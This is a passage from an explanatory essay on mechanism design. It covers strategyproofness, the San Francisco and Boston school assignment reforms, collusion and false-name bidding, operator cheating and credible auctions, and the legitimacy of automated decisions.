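The economist Shengwu Li formalised this difference in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, compared with any other strategy, its worst possible result from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the other's best. A mechanism in which everyone has such a strategy is obviously strategyproof. In Li's laboratory experiments, people played the dominant strategy more often when it was obvious. A designer can make serial dictatorship obviously strategyproof, for example, by having people take turns picking from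 what is left, so that each person only has to take her favourite. In the experiment with hints, people submitted rankings in advance instead, and nearly 30% of the lists were dishonest.

Designers can't always do this. As Rees-Jones and Skowronek note, no obviously strategyproof mechanism exists for stable two-sided matching, so a school system that must respect priorities has to rely on people's understanding or on good advice. Obviously strategyproof mechanisms also tend to need several rounds, and participants must be available for each one. A bidder who suspects that the operator is inventing rivals may not find it obvious that honest bidding is best.

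### School assignment in San Francisco

A mechanism can also fail people who understand it if they can't use the options it offers. In 2011, San Francisco's school district adopted a variant of top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, and let families rank as many schools as they liked. The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give fairer access to opportunities and make the process transparent. In December 2018, after finding that segregation had increased, the Board of Education voted to replace the system.

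Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, examined school district documents, Reddit posts and the records of 4,594 kindergarten applicants from 2017, and interviewed 13 parents. They argue that the district's school assignment system relied on false assumptions about families, including that families know their preferences. The district had 72 elementary programmes, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. None of the parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and many believed it was mostly random, although it used chance only to break ties. One parent had been advised both to list as many schools as possible and to list only two.

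Another assumption was that a family can use any school on the list. A district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill to a parent who had no car and whose child had special needs. The parent was free to rank the school, but could not have got the child there on a bad day.

Children who lived near the lowest-scoring schools had priority, and the records show how misleading a measure of satisfied preferences can be.

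| | Children with this priority | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Schools listed, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Third-graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The system strongly favoured disadvantaged children, according to the second row. But families leave out schools that they cannot reach or have never heard of, so the first-choice rate counts a placement as a success even when the family had few schools to choose from. The priority did help, since only 31.6% of third-graders at these children's average neighbourhood school met the standard. The shorter lists may mean that families had less time to research schools, or that families who were almost sure of their first choice saw no reason to add more.

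The proof that the mechanism was strategyproof remained valid throughout, but it did not cover segregation. If 100 families from one group rank East School first, 100 from another rank West School first, and each school has 100 places, everyone gets their first choice and the schools are completely segregated. A district that wants mixed schools has to include integration in the property it proves, then measure integration every year.

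The study interviewed few poor families, and all 12 parents who gave their background lived with someone who had a degree. It also did not compare the results with what would have happened under another system, so it cannot show how much of the increase in segregation the algorithm caused.

Robertson and colleagues recommend that districts publish the chances of admission to each school, offer appeals that require little of families, and involve families early in the design. They also suggest asking families how much they value things such as distance and language programmes, instead of only asking them to rank schools. They warn that some goals need other methods, because an assignment algorithm can move children to better-resourced schools but can't improve the schools in their own neighbourhoods.

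### Coalitions and false identities

Strategyproofness ensures that no participant gains by lying alone, but participants may still gain by colluding. Suppose three bidders in a sealed second-price auction value an item at 10, 7 and 4. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 7, for a gain of 3. If the first pays the second 1 to stay away, the price falls to 4. The first bidder gains 5 after the bribe, the second gains 1 and the seller loses 3.

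This deal is stable because the second bidder would still lose the auction if she took the bribe and bid 7 anyway. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the first bidder would bid just over 4, and the second could take the bribe and then win with a bid of 5. Colluding bidders therefore find it harder to trust one another in a first-price auction. In the second-price auction, a minimum price of 6 would limit the seller's loss to 1.

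An obviously strategyproof mechanism offers some extra protection, since no coalition can make all its members strictly better off unless they pay one another. This is because the first member to depart from honest play would do so at a point where the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of departing. Bribes get around this protection, and the deal above works equally well in an ascending auction.

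One person with several accounts can act as a coalition. Suppose a city sells two neighbouring market stalls by the VCG mechanism, which charges each winner for the value that others lose. Ada and Bo each need both stalls. Ada values the pair at 10 and Bo values it at 8, so Ada should win and pay 8. But Bo registers as two traders, each claiming that a single stall is worth 10. Their claims total 20, so they win. If either trader were absent, the others could receive at most 10 in claimed value, which is what they receive now, so neither trader pays anything. Bo gets both stalls free, even though Ada values them more.

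Lotteries are even easier to attack. If ten people enter a draw for one flat, each has a 10% chance. If one of them adds five invented names, her chance rises to 6/15, or 40%.

An operator can look for groups of accounts with the same address or payment card, and for bidders who seem to take turns winning. Neither pattern proves wrongdoing, since relatives share addresses and two builders may avoid each other's contracts because they are both busy. Identity checks prevent most false names but may exclude people without documents, who are often the people a public lottery is supposed to help. The city could also sell each stall at a fixed price that doesn't depend on the bids. Extra names would then not lower the price Bo pays, though the city might set it too high or too low.

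### Software participants

When software reports on someone's behalf, the proof's assumptions about behaviour apply to the software. The auction agents that Fish and colleagues tested earned very different profits depending on which of two reminders their instructions included, although neither reminder changed the payoffs. So an operator can't assume that an agent will play well just because its owner told it to maximise profit.

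Software is easier to test than people. In a second-price auction, a tester can tell a software agent that the item is worth 10, vary the wording and the rival bids, and record how often it bids 10. If it does so in all of 300 independent runs, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost ten wrong bids in every thousand, or almost ten a day for an agent that bids a thousand times a day. The result applies only to the tested version and to instructions like those in the test.

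Several participants may use the same model, so their errors may not be independent. An approximately strategyproof rule may then offer little protection, just as it may when one organisation controls many of the reports. The model's supplier might also prefer certain outcomes. If the mechanism is strategyproof, the operator can avoid both problems by supplying a short, fixed program that reports whatever value the owner enters. An owner who acts alone could not do better with a more sophisticated agent.

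If a mechanism has no dominant strategies, even well-designed software may be unable to find an equilibrium. Stenseke illustrates the general difficulty with a salad bar, where 30 ingredients make more than a billion possible salads. If taste depends on the whole combination, finding the best salad could mean trying them all, which would take about 34 years at one per second. Computer scientists have shown that finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the agents can't find an equilibrium in the time available, a proof that every equilibrium is safe may not help the operator predict what they will do. Dominant strategies avoid this problem. So do signals like the ones at the robots' crossing, because a computer can quickly find a correlated equilibrium from a complete payoff table.

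### When the operator cheats

Proofs about mechanisms usually assume that the operator follows the announced rules. Suppose the two highest bids in a sealed second-price auction are 10 and 7. The winner should pay 7, but the operator can invent a bid of 9.9 and collect 9.9 instead. The winner can't detect this, because she sees only that she won and how much she paid, and a real rival could have bid 9.9.

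*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened had the operator followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if no safe departure would benefit the operator. The paper describes an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. It also quotes an online advertising newsletter, which reported that some sellers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

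An operator can cheat by changing what it tells people as well as by changing the result. Suppose a broker takes a 10% commission and a seller asks for 100. The broker can quote the buyer 120 and, if the buyer accepts, pay the seller as if the price had been 100 and keep the extra 20. Neither the buyer nor the seller can detect this without talking to the other.

### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can be sealed, strategyproof and credible at once. In a sealed auction, each bidder acts once without seeing what anyone else has done. The theorem covers the sale of one item where only the winner pays and the operator communicates privately with each bidder. It assumes that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which must meet a standard regularity condition. The familiar auctions each have two of the three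 properties when the minimum price is set to maximise revenue.

| Auction | Sealed | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so the operator can't raise the price by inventing a rival bid. But bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid.

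The ascending auction is credible because the operator doesn't learn how much the winner would have paid. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and the operator sets the revenue-maximising minimum price of 6. The last rival leaves at 7. The operator could stop and collect 7, or pretend that the rival is still bidding and let the price rise to 8. The remaining bidder's value is between 7 and 12, so she would stay until 8 with probability 4/5, and the operator would collect 6.4 on average. Pushing the price to 9 would yield an average of only 5.4.

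This argument depends on the minimum price. If the operator had promised to sell with no minimum and the last rival left at 3, stopping there would yield 3. Using invented bids to push the price to 6 would succeed with probability 6/9 and yield 4 on average. A public body that sets no minimum, so that the item always goes to someone, is tempted to invent bids if it also cares about revenue.

The first-price auction stops being credible if the operator has private information about its own costs. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which two bidders each value an item at either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The operator is supposed to set a minimum price of 1 if its cost is 0, and 2 if its cost is 0.7. If the cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 1.67, the operator can tell the second bidder that the minimum is 2. Half the time the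 second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the operator accepts the 1.67, so it collects 1.83 on average. Bidders who expect this will bid less, and the operator earns less profit than if it could bind itself to the rules.

Banchio and colleagues prove that, with private costs, no sealed auction can be both credible and as profitable as possible. The ascending auction can be both, even if the operator contacts each bidder separately.

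The trilemma is about auctions, but the same danger exists in other systems. *Supplement to “Credible Auctions”* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) applies credibility to sales of several items and to a simple public good. A school district could give the last place at a popular school to an official's child and tell the next family that the school was full. The family could not tell that anything was wrong.

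### Public rules, audits and cryptographic proofs

The simplest remedy is to let participants see more. If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same time, the operator could not misrepresent one bidder to another. In the example with private costs, Banchio and colleagues show that publicly announcing the minimum price makes the first-price auction credible again. Publishing only the final price does not make a second-price auction credible, because each losing bidder may assume that someone else made the second-highest bid.

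Publishing more has drawbacks. Some bidders need privacy, and Akbarpour and Li mention that hiding the winner's name gives colluding bidders a reason to break their deal. Full publication would make it harder for the operator to cheat but easier for colluding bidders to enforce a deal. Giving the complete records to an independent auditor avoids this conflict, as long as the auditor can contact the bidders and confirm that they exist. The auditor can also enter bids of 10 and 7 under two ordinary names and check that the winner pays 7, or the highest real bid between 7 and 10 if there is one.

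The penalty must be larger when audits are rarer, as with fines for price collusion. The invented bid of 9.9 brings the operator an extra 2.9. If the auditor checks one auction in 20 and always detects the fraud, the penalty must be at least 58 to offset the gain.

An operator can also use cryptography to prove, without revealing the bids, that it ran the published rule correctly. This doesn't prove that the bids were real. If the operator adds a fake bid of 9.9 to real bids of 10 and 7, the proof will still pass, because 9.9 is the second-highest bid entered.

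To prevent this, everyone can submit a cryptographic commitment, which hides a bid but stops the bidder from changing it later, before anyone reveals a bid. The operator can still commit to invented bids, but it must choose them before it sees the real ones. Suppose it commits to bids of 8, 9 and 11, and the real bids are 10 and 7. It could raise the price from 7 to 9 by revealing the 8 and the 9 and withholding the 11. But if every commitment requires a deposit of 3, which goes to the winner when a bid is withheld, the operator gains 2 and loses 3.

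*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that Chitra and colleagues adapted such an auction, first designed for blockchains, to any channel on which everyone sees the same messages. It also reports that Ganesh and Zhang extended the auction to some sales of several items, such as identical items with a limit of one per bidder. Their proof requires a condition on the distribution of bidders' values, and they show that the auction is not credible when the limits on who can win together are more complicated.

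Cryptography and public announcements can't stop the operator from making a private deal before the auction begins. Banchio and colleagues consider an operator that conspires with one bidder before announcing the minimum price. A first-price auction may not be credible against this kind of deal, but an ascending auction still is.

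## Whether a guaranteed outcome is a legitimate decision

An operator can prove that it followed its announced rules exactly and still have had no right to set them. Romanova's software director discards illegitimate strategies before it chooses among the rest, but someone has to specify which strategies are illegitimate. To do that, they need an account of why this operator, rather than someone else or no one, may make decisions that bind other people.

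### Four separate claims

Suppose a city hires a company to assign its empty flats using software, and the company says its system is legitimate. The company might mean that the system is lawful, that tenants accept it, that it produces good results, or that the city and the company are entitled to decide who lives where. Each of these claims can be true even if others are false.

Courts can use their lawful powers and still produce terrible results. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) cites the hundreds of British postmasters whom courts convicted of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software.

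People can also accept a system that doesn't deserve their acceptance. Social scientists often follow Max Weber in treating an institution as legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. Stone and Mittelstadt object in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that such beliefs can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning services they use every day, software looks objective, and companies keep its workings secret. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a system needs public support to keep running, and campaigners can force changes by threatening that support. But a survey in which 90% of tenants approve of the housing software would not establish that the software is legitimate.

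Good results don't confer entitlement either. Someone who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does still has no right to take over the accounts. Conversely, apartheid South Africa had an illegitimate government, but there was good reason to let it enforce the law against murder. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who exercises power, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Entitlement concerns who exercises power, whereas fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how they exercise it.

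Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, disagree and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do better. A proof that the housing software minimises homelessness would then count directly towards the legitimacy of the company's power. But the proof would not be enough, because the company would also need to show that minimising homelessness was the right end and that it had compared the software with the feasible alternatives.

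Barocas and colleagues put legitimacy before fairness between groups. For example, equalising the error rates of facial recognition across races does not address the objection that it is used for oppression. They also say a decision can be arbitrary because the operator applies its rules inconsistently, or because it has no good reason for the rules it applies consistently, like a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that legitimacy comes first, but say that tests of this kind do not settle whether the operator is entitled to decide. Tenants could still ask who put the housing company in charge, even if its rules were consistent and well reasoned.

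An insurer that already has legal authority to set premiums may not need new authority to set them with software. But in Stone and Mittelstadt's view, an operator does need new authority when automation changes who holds the power or what the power is. For example, when American courts began to use risk scores from the company Northpointe in pretrial detention decisions, the company gained influence over people's liberty that had belonged to the state.

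### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three theories of where entitlement comes from, and expect different theories to suit different systems.

On the consent theory, power over people is compatible with their freedom if they have agreed to it. Their agreement must be informed, which requires knowing that the operator uses an automated system and understanding roughly how it works and what data it relies on. It must also be voluntary, which requires a reasonable alternative. Many systems meet neither condition. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and the nearest school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face a system they haven't validly consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can support low-stakes systems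 at best.

Mechanism designers use a condition that resembles consent, called voluntary participation, which requires that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out. Suppose a homeless woman values staying out of a housing mechanism at 0 and a damp flat with an abusive contract at 1. Offering her the flat satisfies the condition. If she would freeze without it, so that staying out is worth −10, the condition holds by a larger margin. But the worse her alternative, the weaker the claim that she agreed freely. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, quotes the philosopher Debra Satz on this problem: a desperate person may gain from a sale that we still have reason to find troubling.

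John Rawls's theory of public reason requires those in power to justify their use of power with reasons that no reasonable person would reject. They can appeal to equal basic rights, for example, but not to the teachings of one religion. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that public reasons could resolve disputes between the operators of algorithms and the people they affect. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Rawls designed the theory for the essentials of a constitution, where agreement is easiest, while operators must settle details. A court that uses risk scores must decide how many harmless people it will detain to prevent one crime, and reasonable people will answer differently. Public reason may work better for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, or within groups such as professions whose members share many beliefs.

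A theorem in game theory shows that no school assignment method can always respect priorities and also be Pareto efficient for students. As Li points out, a policymaker therefore cannot have a duty to provide both. The theorem doesn't show which one to give up.

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation. On this theory, power is objectionable when it places some people above others, and the remedy is to give everyone equal influence over collective decisions. Citizens can exercise that influence by electing representatives on clear platforms and contesting their decisions afterwards, without voting on every technical detail. A legislature can set general rules and leave technical matters to experts, as it does when it bans discrimination in insurance but lets companies calculate the premiums. Wealth and education give some citizens more influence than others in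 every real democracy, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat this kind of legitimacy as a matter of degree.

A mechanism can give people equal votes without giving them equal influence over what matters. Suppose 1,000 residents set a daily road charge by the median rule, and the operator accepts only figures from 3 to 5. If 900 of them want no charge, the lowest figure they can report is 3, so the charge is 3. The rule is strategyproof and counts every report equally, but the operator decided the result when it set the lower limit.

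A designer could present that limit as a technical detail, and such choices are common. Prien's *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making* reports that Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König argue that the traditional basis of legitimacy in public administration is no longer enough once officials can obtain particular outcomes by adjusting a system's parameters in advance. They propose involving stakeholders in both the decision to adopt a system and its design. Their model relies on critical journalism and a public that understands algorithms, neither of which an operator can supply alone.

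### What a proof can supply

Some parts of a claim to legitimacy are suitable for proof and others are not.

| Claim | What a proof can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator followed the stated procedure | The program ran correctly on the recorded inputs | The inputs were genuine |
| Nobody gained by lying | Honesty is a dominant strategy for the preferences in the model | People have such preferences and acted alone |
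| Harm stayed below a limit | The limit holds in every predicted outcome | The model includes everyone at risk |
| The goal was right | Which goals are achievable together | Why this goal matters more than others |
| The right people chose the goal | Nothing | Who decided, and with what authority |
| People could contest the decision | Whether the appeal rules reward lying | Someone will listen and can change the result |

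A proof can also hide a disagreement about the goal. Barocas and colleagues discuss software that an American healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs, and it underestimated how much black patients would benefit, because they tended to cost less than equally ill patients of other races. The usual explanation is that the developers chose a poor measure of need. Barocas and colleagues point out that the managers may instead have wanted to cut costs. In that case, the software did what they wanted, and the objection is to the goal. A proof that the software predicts costs as accurately as possible would be valid in either case.

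To contest a decision, people must be able to raise facts that the designer didn't foresee. In another example, an assessor was completing a form that determined whether a sick person would get a carer. The assessor entered "none" in the field for foot problems because the person was an amputee. A caseworker would have seen that this answer was absurd, but the software had nowhere to record that.

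However, a proven guarantee can fail once appeals are added. Suppose a school district uses deferred acceptance and then lets anyone who got their third choice or worse move to their first choice on appeal. One family wants Hill School most and Lake School next, and has enough priority for Lake but not for Hill. If it lists them honestly, it gets Lake, its second choice, and cannot appeal. If it instead ranks Hill first, a school certain to reject it second, and Lake third, it gets Lake and can move to Hill on appeal. The combined system is therefore not strategyproof, although deferred acceptance alone is.

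The district can avoid this by limiting appeals to factual errors, such as a sibling missing from the records. But then nobody can use an appeal to argue that siblings should not have priority. The district needs a separate public process for that, with any changes taking effect in a later year.

### The Boston school reform

Until 2005, Boston assigned school places by a method that economists now call the Boston mechanism. The district first considered everyone's first choices, and each school admitted its highest-priority applicants until it was full. Those places were final. The district then considered second choices for the remaining places, and so on. If every family ranked schools honestly, the result was Pareto efficient. But a family that listed a school it couldn't get as its first choice would fall behind everyone who had listed the family's second-choice school first. Newspapers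 advised parents on how to rank schools strategically.

We can return to Maya, Noor and Omar from the deferred acceptance example to see who loses out. Their preferences and priorities are unchanged. Maya has the highest priority at Hill, followed by Omar and then Noor, and Noor has the highest priority at Lake. A family that ranks schools strategically lists first the school where it has the highest priority.

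| Method | Who plays the system | Maya gets | Noor gets | Omar gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | Nobody | Lake (1st choice) | Mill (3rd) | Hill (1st) |
| Boston mechanism | Noor | Mill (3rd) | Lake (2nd) | Hill (1st) |
| Boston mechanism | Noor and Maya | Hill (2nd) | Lake (2nd) | Mill (3rd) |
| Deferred acceptance | Nobody needs to | Hill (2nd) | Lake (2nd) | Mill (3rd) |

When only Noor's family ranks schools strategically, Maya ends up at her last choice despite having the highest priority at Hill. Deferred acceptance gives Maya a place at Hill when her family ranks honestly, which she could otherwise have got only if they ranked strategically. It also takes that place from Omar, who had it only because Maya's family had not used her priority.

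In 2003, the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez published a critique of the Boston mechanism. Sönmez recounts that a *Boston Globe* article about the critique helped him approach the school district, and that he presented the case for reform to officials that October. The officials were using families' lists to judge how popular each school was, so false lists misled them. They gave the economists records from earlier years, which confirmed that families were behaving strategically.

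A district task force recommended top trading cycles in 2004, but officials chose deferred acceptance instead. They objected that trading priorities would undermine the district's purposes in granting them, and that families would find the trades hard to understand and might still try to manipulate the system. In May 2005, they told the Boston School Committee that a strategyproof method "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The committee voted for the change in June, and it took effect the following school year.

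The fairness argument is good because it doesn't depend on the average result. Under the old rules, two children with the same preferences and priorities could get different places because one had better-informed parents. But Sönmez notes that Abdulkadiroğlu and other economists later argued that the Boston mechanism can be more efficient in some settings. Suppose three families rank three schools in the same order and have equal priority. Two value the schools at 8, 2 and 0, and the third values them at 6, 4 and 0. Under deferred acceptance with random tie-breaking, each family gets 3.3 on average. Under the Boston mechanism, the third family can put the second school first and be certain of getting 4. Each of the other two then has an even chance of getting the best school, for an average of 4. All three do better because the mechanism lets them show how strongly they prefer each school.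 This depends on every family understanding the game.

The reform also left the number of places at good schools unchanged, as the *Globe* pointed out at the time. It could not help families learn about those schools or get their children to them, the obstacles that parents described in San Francisco.

### A priority that did nothing

According to official documents, from 1999 to 2013 Boston gave children who lived nearby priority for half the places at each school. Sönmez reports that the software filled the places with and without this priority in an order that in effect cancelled the policy, because the system's operators had not understood the consequences of that coding decision.

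Suppose a school has 100 places, 50 of which give priority to local children, and 100 local children and 100 others apply. Each child has a random number, and the lowest numbers win. For simplicity, assume the numbers are spread evenly across both groups. If the software fills the priority places first, they go to the 50 local children with the lowest numbers. The other 50 places are open to everyone, but the remaining local children all have high numbers, so those places go to children from elsewhere. The school admits 50 children from each group, as it would with no local priority. If the software fills the open places first, 25 go to local children and 25 to others, and the 50 priority places then go to local children, so the school admits 75 local children.

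Sönmez and his colleagues showed the district what was happening. In 2013, Superintendent Carol Johnson told the committee that the priority did not help children attend schools closer to home, and the district removed it.

Both orders follow the stated rule of priority for half the places, and both allow a strategyproof mechanism. Yet the choice between them could change who gets a quarter of the places at this school. A committee vote cannot authorise an effect that the members don't know about. Supporters and opponents of the priority had argued for years over a policy that had almost no effect, and discovering this required specialists with access to the data.

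### Hitzig's normative gap

In *The normative gap*, Hitzig (2019) uses the Boston case to criticize mechanism design more broadly. Philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which describes justice in a society where people and institutions behave as they should, from non-ideal theory, which asks what to do when they don't. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory into practice, opening a "normative gap" between what policymakers want and the goals built into the design. She also draws on the idea that economic models can change the world they are meant to describe.

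For example, in a simplified city, a good school and a bad one each have 100 places, and the 100 children who live near the good school have priority there. All 200 families prefer the good school, so deferred acceptance gives all its places to the neighbours. No family gains by lying about its preferences, and no child loses a place to someone with lower priority. This might be fair if every family had had the same chance to live near the good school. If high rents kept the other families out, the mechanism gives the better school to children from richer families, even though both guarantees still hold.

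The proofs can also make it harder to object to an outcome. Economists say that a child has "justified envy" if she prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority there. A parent from the poorer district who complains that the result is unfair can therefore be told, correctly, that her child's envy is not justified. But she objects to the priorities themselves, which the definition takes as given. To press her complaint, she has to find out who set them and persuade people to reconsider what the term implies is settled. Hitzig warns that mechanism design may in this way make it harder for people to criticise public policy and serve as a "technology of depoliticization".

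The argument doesn't show that the old system was better, since that system also used priorities and penalised families who didn't understand the game. Boston's record on depoliticisation is mixed. Officials publicly explained why they preferred one mechanism to another, and economic analysis eventually exposed the problem with local priority. But the problem lasted until 2013, and few parents could have found it themselves.

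### Replies from Li and Sönmez

Li, writing before Hitzig, proposes a division of labour called "informed neutrality" that addresses part of her concern. In Li's view, designers should study the outcomes of each set of rules and leave fundamental ethical questions to policymakers, stakeholders and ethicists. Designers should also learn which features, such as fairness, privacy and individual liberty, matter on any reasonable ethical theory, and define them precisely enough to show how they conflict.

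He illustrates it with an imaginary policymaker who wants advice on an auction. One adviser suggests raising revenue with a rule under which bidder A must offer $110 to beat B's $100. When the policymaker calls this unfair, the adviser replies that only total utility matters. A second adviser clarifies the choice by explaining that the rule treats the bidders unequally but brings their expected gains closer together, then leaves the decision to the policymaker by asking which kind of fairness he cares about.

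Li also rejects the idea that satisfying preferences is all that matters. He argues that letting students choose their courses would still be valuable even if a university could predict which ones they wanted. This is close to the argument about managing a friend's money. Knowing what people want does not give an operator the right to decide for them.

Neutrality is difficult, however, because designers still choose which features to define and study. Envy and efficiency have precise definitions and many theorems, but Li acknowledges that designers don't yet know how to state some of the ethically relevant features of markets. A policymaker who chooses from a list of theorems may overlook whatever the list leaves out. Neutral advice also doesn't give decision-making authority to an official who lacked it.

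Sönmez replies to Hitzig that his "minimalist" approach starts from an existing institution and the aims its stakeholders already have. The designer finds where the institution fails to meet those aims and changes only what causes the failure. If exactly one mechanism satisfies all the aims, he argues, the designer has introduced no normative gap. If several do, the designer should show policymakers all of them, or at least a representative selection. He adds that officials can create a gap without economists' involvement, as Boston's did with local priority.

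He also cites two reforms in which design economists took no part. England banned its version of the Boston mechanism in 2007, and the education secretary complained that it forced parents to play an "admissions game". Chicago made a similar reform in 2009. These reforms are good evidence that economists did not invent the objection to strategising and impose it on Boston, but they are weaker evidence about whether the families with most at stake would have put that objection first.

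Sönmez's approach depends on whose aims the designer counts. Boston's families, officials and task force did not all want the same thing, and somebody had to decide which wishes became formal requirements. If only one mechanism satisfies a district's two stated aims, adding racial integration as a third may leave none. A designer who changes as little as possible also leaves in place any injustice that the stated aims don't address. The approach reduces the risk that designers will substitute their own goals for the policymakers', but it doesn't settle whether the policymakers' goals have any authority.

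### What the law adds

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score a company calculates for a person can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

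Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The organisation using the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision. But the Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, so an ordinary deferred acceptance program would probably fall outside it. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so operators should check which provisions are in force.

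Both rights concern decisions about individuals. They can help a parent find out why her child was rejected, or correct an error, but they give her no vote on the priorities.

### When a claim to guarantee legitimacy would be sound

A designer can defend a conditional claim, that if a body had the authority to adopt a rule, every predicted outcome is one that the body authorised. For that claim to hold, and for the "if" to be true, the designer needs evidence of the following:

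1. **A source of authority.** The claimant names the theory of entitlement it relies on and supports it. If it relies on consent, it shows what people knew and what alternatives they had. If it relies on democratic authorisation, it identifies the law or vote.
2. **Authority over this use.** The authority covers everyone whose choices affect the outcome, including software suppliers, and covers the power they now have.
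3. **Approval of the decisive choices.** The authorising body has seen, with examples of the results, what difference each one makes. These choices include who gets priority, which reports the system accepts and the order in which it fills places.
4. **A match between the approval and the software.** The property proved is the one the body approved, and tests on real cases show that the system delivers it.
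5. **A way to contest.** Anyone affected, including people who never took part, can get errors in their own case corrected and can challenge the rule itself before someone with the power to change it.
6. **An end date.** The body reviews the system at fixed intervals, and sooner if an assumption of the proof turns out to be false.

Boston's adoption of deferred acceptance meets this standard fairly well. A public body chose it after officials had explained their reasons and considered a serious alternative. The local priority fails the third and fourth conditions, because the committee didn't know that the order of filling places mattered and the software didn't produce the result described in the documents.

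If the housing company met all six conditions, it could truthfully say that it had assigned the flats as decided by a body entitled to make that decision. Its proof would support the claim about how it assigned them, but the city would have to provide the evidence that the body was entitled to decide.
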